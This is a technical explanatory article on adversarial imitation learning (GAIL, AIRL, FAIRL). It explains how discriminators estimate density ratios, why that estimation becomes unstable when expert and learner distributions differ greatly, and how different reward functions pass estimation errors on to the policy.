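# Density-Ratio Estimation and Training Instability in Adversarial Imitation Learning

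## How adversarial imitation learning works and where the density ratio enters

Adversarial imitation learning methods train an agent, the learner, to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the learner as optimising its policy against an adversarial reward that distinguishes its behaviour from the expert's. That reward comes from a classifier that directly or indirectly estimates a density ratio, which is how much more often the expert takes a given action in a given situation than the learner does.

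### From copying actions to matching visits

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the environment is in a state s, the learner picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every step also yields a numerical reward r(s,a), and the learner learns by trial and error to raise its expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In imitation learning, the learner is given no reward, only demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an expert policy πE.

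Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state. It takes little compute and needs no interaction with the environment. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) explains its best-known weakness, covariate shift. A small mistake carries the learner into a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. If a cloned policy errs independently on 1 per cent of steps, it has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing 100 steps without an error. After the first error, the 1 per cent rate may no longer hold, because it describes the policy's behaviour only in the expert's states.

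The adversarial approach changes the target. It compares whole patterns of visits, and the tool for this is the occupancy measure, the discounted distribution of state-action pairs that a policy produces:

ρπ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σt γ^t P(st = s, at = a | π)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the values sum to one. The expected return of π is the average of r(s,a) under ρπ, divided by (1 − γ). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, including the expert's unstated one. Similar occupancy measures also give similar returns. If rewards lie between −R and R, the imitation gap (the difference in expected return between expert and learner) is at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between ρπ and ρE. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, the gap is at most 2R, while the largest possible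 return is 100R. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) uses a bound of this kind to justify matching occupancy measures.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, compared cloning with two adversarial methods on four simulated robots. One of them, FAIRL, minimises the same kind of divergence as cloning, but over states and actions together rather than actions alone. With four demonstrations on the HalfCheetah running task, cloning reached a return of −62 and FAIRL reached 7,924. With 32 demonstrations, cloning reached only 872. The gap between the methods is far larger than the spread across the three random seeds. This supports the case for matching states, but FAIRL also had access to the environment, which cloning lacks, and the experiment cannot separate the two advantages.

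### One round of the GAIL loop

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the founding method, known as GAIL. Ho and Ermon started from inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a reward under which the expert looks optimal and then trains a policy on it. Many such algorithms need a lot of computation because they run reinforcement learning again for every new guess at the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together are equivalent to finding the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to ρE, with a bonus for randomness. The measure of closeness depends on how the first stage penalises candidate rewards. With no penalty, the resulting policy's occupancy measure matches ρE exactly.

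Exact matching is of little use with finite data because most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the demonstrations, and a learner that matched the recorded frequencies would have to avoid every missing pair. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that leads to a smoother measure of closeness, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and to an algorithm that can reduce this divergence using samples.

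1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Update the discriminator D(s,a), a neural network whose output is the probability that a pair came from the expert. The update raises the average of log D on expert pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on policy pairs, which is the same as lowering the usual cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier.
3. Give each pair the policy visited the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is larger the more expert-like the pair looks to the classifier.
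4. Take one reinforcement-learning step on that reward, then return to the start with the new policy.

For the last step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. (In their notation, D is the probability that a pair came from the learner, so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas.) The method is modelled on generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique that trains a generator and a classifier against each other to produce realistic images. The policy takes the place of the generator, but unlike an image generator, it cannot receive gradients directly through the classifier, because its output passes through an environment whose dynamics are unknown. The loop therefore needs a reward and reinforcement learning.

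On nine control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size that Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioral cloning never passed 60 per cent. Cloning needed less expert data than GAIL on one easy reaching task. But GAIL needed about as many environment samples as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

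### Why the discriminator's logit is the log density ratio

Suppose the discriminator could take any value at each pair, independently of all others. At a given pair (s,a) the training objective is then

ρE log D + ρπ log(1 − D)

and its derivative with respect to D is ρE/D − ρπ/(1 − D). The derivative is zero at exactly one point:

D = ρE / (ρE + ρπ)

The second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. The network computes the logit, ℓ = log D − log(1 − D), before converting it to a probability. For the optimal D, the logit equals log ρE − log ρπ, the log of the density ratio. A classifier trained only to distinguish expert pairs from policy pairs therefore estimates the ratio of their densities without an explicit formula for either one.

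This result assumes equal numbers of expert and policy pairs. More generally, Arenz and Neumann (2020) show in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that if a fraction z of the training pairs comes from the expert, the optimal logit is the log density ratio plus log(z/(1 − z)). With two policy pairs for every expert pair, every logit is therefore 0.69 below the log density ratio.

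In a problem with one state and two actions, for example, the occupancy measure is just the action probabilities. Suppose the expert goes left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent.

| Policy (left/right) | Ratio, left | Optimal D, left | Logit, left | Ratio, right | Optimal D, right | Logit, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.6 | 0.615 | 0.47 | 0.4 | 0.286 | −0.92 |
| 80/20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
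| 95/5 | 0.84 | 0.457 | −0.17 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |

For the 50/50 policy, a left move is weak evidence of the expert and a right move is stronger evidence of the learner. When the policy matches the expert, even the best possible discriminator can only guess, and its logits are zero. If the policy goes left more often than the expert, both logits change sign.

### How a divergence yields a reward

The Jensen-Shannon divergence belongs to a wider family. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it over the policy's visits, evaluated at the density ratio u = ρE/ρπ:

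Df(ρE‖ρπ) = average of f(u) under ρπ

This is an f-divergence, which is never negative and is zero when the two distributions agree. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL divergence, the average log density ratio under the expert. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL divergence, the average negative log density ratio under the policy. In the example with the 50/50 policy, the forward KL divergence is 0.193 nats and the reverse is 0.223 nats.

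The formula contains densities that nobody knows. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, adopt a standard way round this, which rewrites the divergence as a maximum over functions T(s,a):

Df(ρE‖ρπ) = max over T of { average of T under ρE − average of f\*(T) under ρπ }

Here f\* is the convex conjugate of f, f\*(t) = max over u of (ut − f(u)). Both terms are now averages, which we can estimate from samples. If the search over T is restricted to a class of functions, such as neural networks of a given size, the result is a lower bound on the divergence. The best value of T at each pair is f′(u), the slope of f at the density ratio u, so searching for T amounts to estimating the ratio.

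With T held fixed, the policy affects the objective only through the second term, and it lowers the objective by raising the average of f\*(T) over its own visits. So f\*(T) can serve as a reward, and at the best T it equals f\*(f′(u)), which depends only on the density ratio u. For reverse KL, f′(u) = −1/u and f\*(t) = −1 − log(−t), so the reward is log u − 1, which is the discriminator's logit minus a constant. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same steps give GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), up to a constant. These constants are harmless when all episodes have the same length.

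Because T is held fixed, the reward is only sure to point in the right direction for a small change of policy. It may not do so for a large one, since T was the best function only for the old policy.

### Two problems that change each other

In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) split reward construction into density-ratio estimation and reward assignment, which uses a formula to turn the ratio into a reward for the policy. That formula is normally fixed in advance, which leaves two learning problems: training a discriminator to estimate the ratio, and optimising the policy on the resulting reward. The first would be ordinary classification if the policy were fixed, and the second would be ordinary reinforcement learning if the discriminator were fixed.

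Each policy step changes ρπ, which supplies half of the discriminator's training data and is the denominator of the density ratio it estimates. Each discriminator step, in turn, changes the policy's reward. In the two-action example, a policy that moves too far before the discriminator is updated can maximise its reward without getting closer to the expert. At 50/50 the logits are 0.47 for left and −0.92 for right, so a policy that maximises this frozen reward goes left every time. Its reverse KL divergence from the expert is then log(1/0.8) = 0.223 nats, the same as at 50/50.

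Arenz and Neumann trace the difficulty of stable training to both halves. The ratio is hard to approximate in high dimensions, especially in regions that neither the current policy nor the expert visits. The reward is specific to the current policy, so a greedy update can quickly invalidate it. Some methods also use a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. The critic has to learn the long-run value of a reward that keeps changing, which *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) identifies as a cause of unstable training.

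Ho and Ermon expected that initialising GAIL with behavioural cloning would speed it up considerably. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, and found very small gains in most environments. The cloned policy usually deteriorated soon after training began, which they attribute to updates from a discriminator and a critic that still had random weights. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They found that when only the policy is pretrained, error in the reward is the dominant source of suboptimality.

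### What "instability" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least four different troubles, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

The most visible is oscillation, in which the policy improves, gets worse and improves again. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) measures this by smoothing the curve of returns and averaging the distance between the raw and smoothed curves. GAIL scored between 6.4 and 10.1 on four locomotion tasks. Another method, RAIL, was steadier on three of them but less steady on the fourth, Ant, where it scored 14.8 against GAIL's 10.1. The measure is crude because it also counts the ordinary noise of single episodes, and because a smoothed curve lags behind a fast-rising one, so rapid learning adds to the score. Some reporting practices hide oscillation altogether. For example, Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the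 best checkpoint of each run, which leaves out any later decline.

In the two-action example, the density ratio for going right is 0.2 divided by the policy's probability of going right, so it diverges, or grows without bound, as that probability approaches zero. Practitioners cap the ratio. Ghasemipour and colleagues clipped the logits to between −10 and 10, which still allows ratios up to about 22,000. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* confines D to between 0.01 and 0.99, so the implied ratio cannot exceed 99.

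Training can also converge on the wrong policy without fluctuating. Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A cloned policy that can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles averages the two and drives into the obstacle, and they argue that the Jensen-Shannon divergence encourages the same kind of averaging. Orsini and colleagues found a subtler case in tasks where a robot that falls over ends the episode early. A reward that is always positive, such as GAIL's, rewards the learner for staying in the episode. It did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when they corrected for early endings. They concluded that the sign of the reward, more than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning.

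Finally, identical set-ups can produce very different results depending on the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the sampling. Chirra and colleagues ran 16 seeds for each configuration and scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1. On a simplified version of the game Breakout, GAIL with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in the discriminator averaged 0.52 with a standard error of 0.10. Over 16 seeds, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.4, so individual runs must have varied widely. With an entropy bonus in place of weight decay, the average was 0.89 and the implied standard deviation about 0.04. Orsini and colleagues instead report the 95th percentile of performance across sampled configurations, which measures what a well-tuned system can achieve but is less useful than the spread across seeds to a practitioner with one robot and one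 training run.

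## Why density ratios are hard to estimate from samples

The optimal discriminator's logit equals the log density ratio, but only with unlimited data. A real discriminator trains on a few thousand pairs and can tell expert from policy almost perfectly while getting the ratio badly wrong. The risk is greatest when expert and policy behave very differently, as they usually do at the start of training.

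### A good classifier with a bad ratio

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, explain the problem with two bell curves. Let the expert's data follow N(m,1), the normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, and let the policy's data follow N(−m,1). The log density ratio at a point x is

−(x − m)²/2 + (x + m)²/2 = 2mx

This is a straight line through zero with slope 2m. The expert's mean is m, so the line's average under the expert is 2m², which is the KL divergence. Logistic regression has exactly the right form for this problem and only has to estimate the slope.

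The best classifier assigns positive x to the expert and negative x to the policy. Every positive slope gives that same rule, so accuracy does not help identify the right slope. Nearly all of the information about the slope comes from samples near zero, where the two densities overlap, and these samples become rare very quickly as the densities move apart.

| KL divergence (nats) | m | Error rate of the best classifier | Samples per expected error |
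|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.24 | 1.3% | 79 |
| 20 | 3.16 | 0.08% | about 1,300 |
| 40 | 4.47 | 0.0004% | about 260,000 |
| 80 | 6.32 | 0.00000001% | about 8 billion |

At m = 3.16 the true slope is 6.32, which gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.0023. Halving the slope raises the loss to 0.0041 and doubling it raises the loss to 0.0031, while random guessing gives 0.69. All three slopes therefore have excellent losses, but they imply very different log ratios. At x = 3.16, a typical expert sample, the log ratio is 10 with the halved slope, 20 with the true slope and 40 with the doubled slope. By the usual large-sample formula, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 2.2, a third of its true value, with 1,000 samples from each side, and about 0.7 with 10,000.

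With smaller samples, the estimate can fail completely. If we draw 100 samples from each distribution, there is an 85 per cent chance that none falls on the wrong side of zero. When that happens, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the fitted slope grows towards infinity. Choi and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially in m², and therefore in the KL divergence.

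In one dimension, a wrong slope still ranks points correctly, but with more dimensions the ranking can also be wrong. For example, the expert may run much faster than the policy and also hold its body slightly differently. If a discriminator already separates the two by speed alone, learning about posture would barely reduce its loss, so its logit may depend little or not at all on posture.

### The density chasm

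Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this failure the density chasm. In their experiments, classification usually estimated the ratio p/q well when the KL divergence of p from q was below about 20 nats, but was often severely inaccurate above that.

"Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation" (Rhodes et al., 2020) argues that a finite sample is enough to make density-ratio estimation fail, and tests this on a toy problem. One distribution was a normal curve with standard deviation 1, and the other was a spike at the same centre with standard deviation 0.000001. The model had the correct form and a single free parameter, set by grid search, which ruled out a wrong model or a poor optimiser as the cause. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth. Among 10,000 draws from the wide curve, the one closest to the centre is typically about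 0.0001 away, a hundred times the width of the spike. The region where the ratio drops from a million to almost nothing therefore contains samples from the spike but none from the wide curve, and without both, the data barely constrain how fast the ratio drops.

Rhodes and colleagues found that error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially, over the range of sample sizes they tried. They note that this agrees with a theoretical result by McAllester and Stratos, who showed that lower bounds on the KL divergence built from density ratios are tight only when the sample size is exponential in that divergence, measured in nats.

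The figure of 20 nats is a rule of thumb. The toy pair is only 13.3 nats apart in the direction that Rhodes and colleagues use, yet 10,000 samples were too few. The two shifted bell curves are 20 nats apart, but 10,000 samples from each determine the slope to within about 11 per cent. The threshold depends on the sample size, the model and how the two distributions differ.

*Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) describes the same problem in terms of the shape of the loss. When the distributions are far apart, many decision boundaries perform about equally well, so the loss is nearly flat around its optimum. The paper cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that normalised gradient descent, which rescales each step so that small gradients do not slow it down, can handle this flatness for a standard class of models. But a better optimiser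 only finds the minimum of the sample loss faster, and in the toy problem that minimum, which grid search had already found, was in the wrong place.

### When the loss has no minimum

With a flexible discriminator, the estimated ratio can also diverge. *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) gives a simple case in which the policy's samples are at the points 1 to R and the expert's are at the points after R. Because the two sets share no point, an estimator that can take any value at each point can raise the ratio without limit on the expert's points and lower it towards zero on the policy's.

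In a continuous space, two finite samples almost never share a point, so a large enough network can separate them without a density chasm, even when the policy has become identical to the expert. Once the network can separate the samples, neither the forward KL loss nor cross-entropy has a minimum, so training has no best estimator to converge to. The forward KL loss is, up to a constant, the average ratio over policy pairs minus the average log ratio over expert pairs, and it falls to minus infinity. Cross-entropy approaches zero without ever reaching it, and the logits grow without limit.

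In practice people use early stopping, which means halting training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. The estimate then depends on when training stopped, and therefore also on the learning rate, the network and its initial weights. Two runs on the same data can stop at different ratios even when both loss curves level off and training appears to have found an optimum. Adversarial imitation limits the discriminator's updates in each round, which has a similar effect, but the basic GAIL loop has no held-out loss for deciding when to stop.

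For simpler models, mathematicians can say exactly when the loss has a minimum. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (Banzato, Drton and colleagues, 2025) studies KLIEP, which models the log ratio as a weighted sum of chosen features and fits it with a loss based on the KL divergence. The loss has a minimum only if the average feature values of the numerator's sample lie strictly inside the convex hull of the denominator's sample, which is the smallest convex region containing all its feature values. If the average lies on the hull's edge, the loss is bounded below but has no minimum, and if it lies outside, the loss falls to minus infinity. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the denominator's values are −1, 0, 1 and 2. A numerator average of 1 gives a minimum, an average of 2 gives a bounded loss without one, and an average of 3 gives an unbounded loss.

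In imitation learning, the ratio is the expert's density divided by the policy's. If one feature is forward speed, and the expert's average speed exceeds the fastest speed the policy has ever reached, then KLIEP has no solution. This result does not carry over directly to cross-entropy, which fails when some boundary completely separates the two samples. A penalty on the weights can give KLIEP a solution, but Banzato and colleagues prove that its strength must be at least the distance from the expert's average features to the convex hull of the policy's features. In their experiments, the penalties used in earlier theory were sometimes too weak. Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation address the same problem by limiting how steep a neural discriminator can be.

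### How fast the error can fall

Kitazawa derived upper and lower bounds on the L_p error that hold for a family of losses based on f-divergences. The L_p error is the average of |û − u|^p under the policy's distribution, raised to the power 1/p, where u is the true ratio ρE/ρπ and û is the estimate. It is the mean absolute error when p = 1 and the root mean square error when p = 2. Larger values of p give more weight to the largest errors.

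The upper bound assumes that

- the data have d ≥ 3 dimensions and lie in a bounded region of diameter Δ;
- expert and policy have positive density in the same places;
- the samples are independent, with N the size of the smaller set;
- log u is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance;
- û is K-Lipschitz, and training stops early according to a validation loss.

For large N and p up to d/2, the error is then at most of the order

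Δ · N^(−1/d) · { L · (average of u^(2p) under ρπ)^(1/(2p)) + K }

The lower bound, for p up to d, also assumes that log u changes by at least 1/L per unit of distance, with L > 1. The expected error is then at least of the order

N^(−1/d) · { (1/L) · exp( ((p − 1)/p) · KL(ρE‖ρπ) − 1 ) − K · Δ }

Kitazawa's informal statement of the theorem has the two arguments of the KL divergence in the opposite order, but the full theorem and its proof have the numerator first, as here. The exponential comes from the average of u^p, which Jensen's inequality bounds:

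average of u^p under ρπ = average of u^(p−1) under ρE ≥ exp((p − 1) · KL(ρE‖ρπ))

The relevant quantity is therefore the forward KL divergence, which is large when the expert often goes where the policy rarely does.

Because of the factor N^(−1/d), halving the error takes 2^d times as many samples. In 20 dimensions, a modest number for a simulated robot, that is about a million times as many. When p is above 1, the error also grows exponentially with the KL divergence. For the root mean square error (p = 2), the exponential factor is exp(KL/2), or about 22,000 at 20 nats. For p = 1 the KL term disappears, but this helps little because the ratio always averages 1 under the policy, so an estimate of zero everywhere has a mean absolute error of exactly 1, however far apart the distributions are.

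The upper bound is better supported than the lower bound. Taken literally, the lower bound's extra assumption cannot hold in three or more dimensions. Any continuous function of several variables has contours along which it stays constant, so it cannot change by a minimum amount between every two points. Also, if the true ratio is K-Lipschitz, it belongs to the class of estimators and has zero error, so no positive lower bound can hold for every estimator in the class. The formula is better read as a scaling argument that a steep ratio changes between neighbouring samples by an amount that cannot be determined from the data.

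Kitazawa's experiments are consistent with that scaling. On 100 synthetic five-dimensional datasets at each KL divergence from 1 to 14 nats, the errors for p = 2 and p = 3 grew sharply with the divergence, and faster for p = 3, while the mean absolute error grew only mildly. At a fixed KL divergence of 3 nats, all three errors rose as the dimension went from 50 to 100 to 200. The results were similar for two different losses, so changing the divergence used in the loss is unlikely to remove the problem.

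Other recent theory drops the assumption that the ratio is bounded. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, proved that neural networks can come within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate for unbounded ratios, provided that the ratio grows no faster than a polynomial and its tail under the denominator's distribution is no heavier than exponential. For the logistic loss, the inverse of the ratio must satisfy the same tail condition. The squared error falls roughly as n^(−2β/(d+2β)), where n is the sample size, d is the dimension of the data and β measures the smoothness of the ratio. With β = 1 and d = 20 that is n^(−1/11), so even the best possible rate can be very slow. They also point out that two normal distributions with equal variances and different means violate the tail condition, because the ratio is then the exponential of a normal variable, so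 the theorem does not cover the bell-curve example. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis for Deep ReLU Feedforward Density-Ratio Estimation with Bregman Divergence*, obtained similar near-optimal bounds for data with finite support and extended their results to unbounded support.

### Why imitation is a hard case

An ordinary starting policy can have a KL divergence of 20 nats from the expert. The KL divergence between occupancy measures is the divergence between the state distributions plus the average divergence between the action distributions in those states. For example, a robot might have ten motors. For each motor, the expert's commands might have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the untrained policy's have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is off by 0.5. Each motor then contributes 1.93 nats, for a total of about 19 before counting any difference in states.

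The demonstrations are few, and the pairs within each one are strongly correlated. Four demonstrations of 1,000 steps contain 4,000 pairs, but consecutive pairs are nearly identical, and only the four trajectories are independent draws. Since N in Kitazawa's bounds is the size of the smaller sample, running the policy for longer cannot make up for a shortage of demonstrations. The discriminator is also trained on the same demonstrations in every round, so it can memorise them.

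The assumption that expert and policy have positive density in the same places may also fail. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) survey this problem across several sciences in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. If the expert reaches a state that the policy never reaches, the ratio does not exist there. If the policy reaches it only rarely, the ratio exists but may have no upper limit, and they place the density chasm in this case. If the two distributions concentrate on different lower-dimensional sets, there are no ordinary densities to divide. This happens in a continuous action space when the expert always takes the same action in a given state, because its actions lie on a lower-dimensional set while a randomised policy spreads over the whole space. The forward KL divergence is then infinite, and a larger sample does not help.

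Comparing state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories avoids one difficulty. A trajectory's density ratio is a product of one-step ratios, and Chen and colleagues show that its second moment can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A second moment of 1.1 per step becomes about 13,800 after 100 steps. Occupancy measures pool the steps instead of multiplying their ratios, which removes this growth but not the coverage problem.

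Error bounds of this kind describe the average error under the distribution that supplied the samples, but the learner uses the estimate to choose a new policy with a different distribution. If the reward is the logit, the next policy's average reward is the average of log(ρE/ρπ) over the states and actions it visits. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, study log ratios between two distributions averaged under a third. They prove a lower bound on the width of any confidence interval valid for all distributions, and this bound grows with the third distribution's KL divergences from the other two. The bound also shrinks as one over the sample size, so it is more useful for identifying what makes the problem hard than for predicting the size of the error in practice.

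*Probability Density Estimation Based Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a ratio of state densities in the reward and identifies a "misleading reward" problem. Where the policy's density is close to zero, a small error in estimating it can produce a very large reward. The paper proposes using 2ρE/(ρE + ρπ) instead, which never exceeds 2 and is twice the output of the optimal discriminator applied to states.

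The error bounds apply to one fixed pair of distributions. Each policy update creates a new pair, and the bounds do not describe how errors carry over between rounds. Repeated estimation can still help, because if the policy improves, the distributions move closer and the ratio becomes easier to estimate. Gutmann and colleagues describe adversarial training in general as continually moving the reference data towards the real data, so that classification stays difficult. Early rewards need not be accurate for this to work, as long as they move the policy in roughly the right direction.

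### Splitting the gap into smaller steps

Telescoping estimation, the remedy that Rhodes and colleagues proposed, replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones. It builds a chain of intermediate datasets between p and q, which they call waymarks, and trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair. The product of the estimated ratios gives the original one:

p/q = (p/m₁) · (m₁/m₂) · … · (m_K/q)

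One way to make a waymark is to draw a random sample from each end and combine them as √(1 − α²) · x_p + α · x_q, with α rising from 0 to 1 along the chain. Because neighbouring datasets overlap heavily, each classifier has plenty of informative samples. On the spike problem, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On normal distributions with up to 320 dimensions, telescoping stayed accurate up to about 80 nats, while the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats.

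The weakness is that each classifier learns only from its own two neighbouring datasets, but the product uses all of them at the same point. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch and did not find it harmful in their experiments. All three later co-authored *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which did find it harmful. That paper took two well-separated normal distributions, N(−1, 0.1) and N(1, 0.2), with three waymarks between them. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training data, but the classifiers and their product were wrong on samples from the two original distributions.

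Their alternative is a single classifier with a class for p, a class for q and one for each auxiliary distribution. The network gives each class a score h, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the optimal probability of a class is its weighted density divided by the total density of the mixture. Dividing the probability for p by the probability for q cancels the total, which leaves

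h_p(x) − h_q(x) = log p(x)/q(x)

This holds wherever any class has positive density. Since one network trains on samples from every class, evaluating it on any of them involves no distribution shift. The auxiliary distributions should overlap with both p and q. Srivastava and colleagues used a single heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution in the example with two normal distributions, and recovered the log ratio much better than a binary classifier did. The proof does not cover finite samples, so the method still relies on choosing auxiliary distributions that put enough data in the gap between p and q.

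Choi and colleagues instead used an invertible neural network to map both datasets into a shared space before classifying them. The ratio is the same in the new space, and the estimates improved on a pair of two-dimensional normal distributions 9 nats apart. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that an invertible map also preserves the KL divergence, so it cannot bring the distributions closer in that sense. It can only make the ratio easier for the classifier to learn. They also report that the method did not work well on their problems.

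Amalanshu and colleagues ran the benchmarks that have come closest so far to testing these estimators in imitation. One uses a gridworld, a simple environment of discrete cells, with the occupancy measures of an expert, an "anti-expert" and a blend of policies. Each estimator received 5,000 samples from each distribution and estimated the log ratio of the first two, averaged under the blend. Another benchmark uses 5,000 simulated pendulum trajectories of 20 steps from each distribution. The researchers compared telescoping, multinomial and several continuous methods, including some based on score matching, with modified versions whose intermediate data pass through the third distribution. The modified versions usually had lower errors, but the modified multinomial method performed poorly on the gridworld.

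These benchmarks measured the error of the estimate without training a policy on it. No published imitation algorithm appears to compute its reward by telescoping. An algorithm that did would have to rebuild the waymarks and retrain the chain of classifiers as the policy changes. Plain binary classification remains in use. For example, *DexDICE* (2026), which learns only from stored data, estimates its ratios with two ordinary discriminators.

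## How the estimated ratio becomes a reward

The discriminator produces a logit ℓ for every state-action pair that the policy visits. This logit is an imperfect estimate of the log density ratio, and a reward assignment function turns it into the policy's reward. The common functions differ in how much of the estimation error reaches the policy. Their rewards also differ in sign, which matters a great deal when an episode can end early.

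### Four functions of the same logit

Most methods turn the estimated ratio into a reward with one of four functions, which Chirra and colleagues list along with the divergence for each. Two of the four use softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)), a smooth version of max(0, x).

| Name | Reward | Divergence | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | softplus(ℓ) = −log(1 − D) | Jensen-Shannon | 0.13 | 0.69 | 3.05 | 4.02 |
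| AIRL | ℓ | reverse KL | −2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ·exp(ℓ) | forward KL | 0.27 | 0 | −60.3 | −218.4 |
| log D | −softplus(−ℓ) | KL(m‖ρE) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

AIRL is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In the last row, m is an equal mixture of ρπ and ρE. Chirra et al. don't name the divergence in that row, but differentiating KL(m‖ρE) with respect to ρπ gives log D up to sign and a constant. Labels vary between papers. For example, Ghasemipour et al. give log D as GAIL's reward.

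A small error in the logit changes the reward by about that error times the slope of the reward function. The slope is 1 for AIRL, D for GAIL, 1 − D for log D and −(1 + ℓ)·exp(ℓ) for FAIRL. If the true logit is 3 and the discriminator outputs 4, AIRL's reward rises by 1, GAIL's by 0.97 and log D by 0.03, while FAIRL's falls by 158. Errors can also be much larger than 1. In the bell-curve example, discriminators with different slopes but almost the same loss gave a typical expert sample logits of 10, 20 and 40. FAIRL's reward is about −220,000 at a logit of 10 and about −9 × 10^18 at 40.

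For negative logits, which are common among the pairs a poor policy visits, GAIL's reward is less sensitive than log D to errors in the logit. At ℓ = −2, 12 per cent of a small error carries through to GAIL's reward, compared with 88 per cent for log D. But GAIL's flat slope reduces signal as well as error. A pair with a logit of −8 looks much more expert-like than one with a logit of −10, yet their GAIL rewards are only 0.0003 and 0.00005. AIRL and log D preserve the difference of 2. GAIL can therefore give the policy very little signal early in training, when expert and policy are far apart.

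Many practitioners cap the reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models, clips the reward for each token to between −β and β to prevent unstable updates. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025), on robot locomotion, uses a reward between 0 and 1. It matters whether the cap applies to the logits or to the reward itself. Ghasemipour's group clipped the logits at ±10, which still allows FAIRL rewards as low as −220,000. When Orsini and colleagues clipped the rewards themselves, FAIRL improved significantly, GAIL's reward improved slightly, and the other two did not improve.

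Rewards can also be too flat. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL on a table game played with a peg and a ball. In a probe, the discriminator's logit fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, so it ranked the distances perfectly. But the logits covered a narrow range, and the discriminator's loss was about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of random guessing. The policy played poorly. A correct ranking helps little if the differences in reward are small compared with the noise in the returns.

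### FAIRL can point the wrong way

FAIRL has problems besides the size of its rewards. The usual recipe gives the policy the reward f\*(f′(u)) at a density ratio u, which for the forward KL divergence is u itself. Ghasemipour's group rejected that reward because its average under the current policy is always 1, which they took to mean that it provides no training signal. They instead used −f(u) = −u log u, whose average under the current policy is the negative of the forward KL divergence.

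That equality holds only for the policy whose visits produced the ratio. Reinforcement learning holds the reward fixed while changing the policy, and in the two-action example this can move the policy away from the expert, who goes left 80 per cent of the time. With the policy at 50/50, FAIRL gives −0.75 for left and 0.37 for right. The average is −0.193, which is minus the forward KL divergence, but a policy that follows these rewards goes right more often. With the policy at 95/5, FAIRL gives 0.14 for left and −5.5 for right, so the policy goes left even more often. The rejected reward u does better. At 50/50 it gives 1.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and its average rises above 1 as soon as the policy shifts left, towards the expert.

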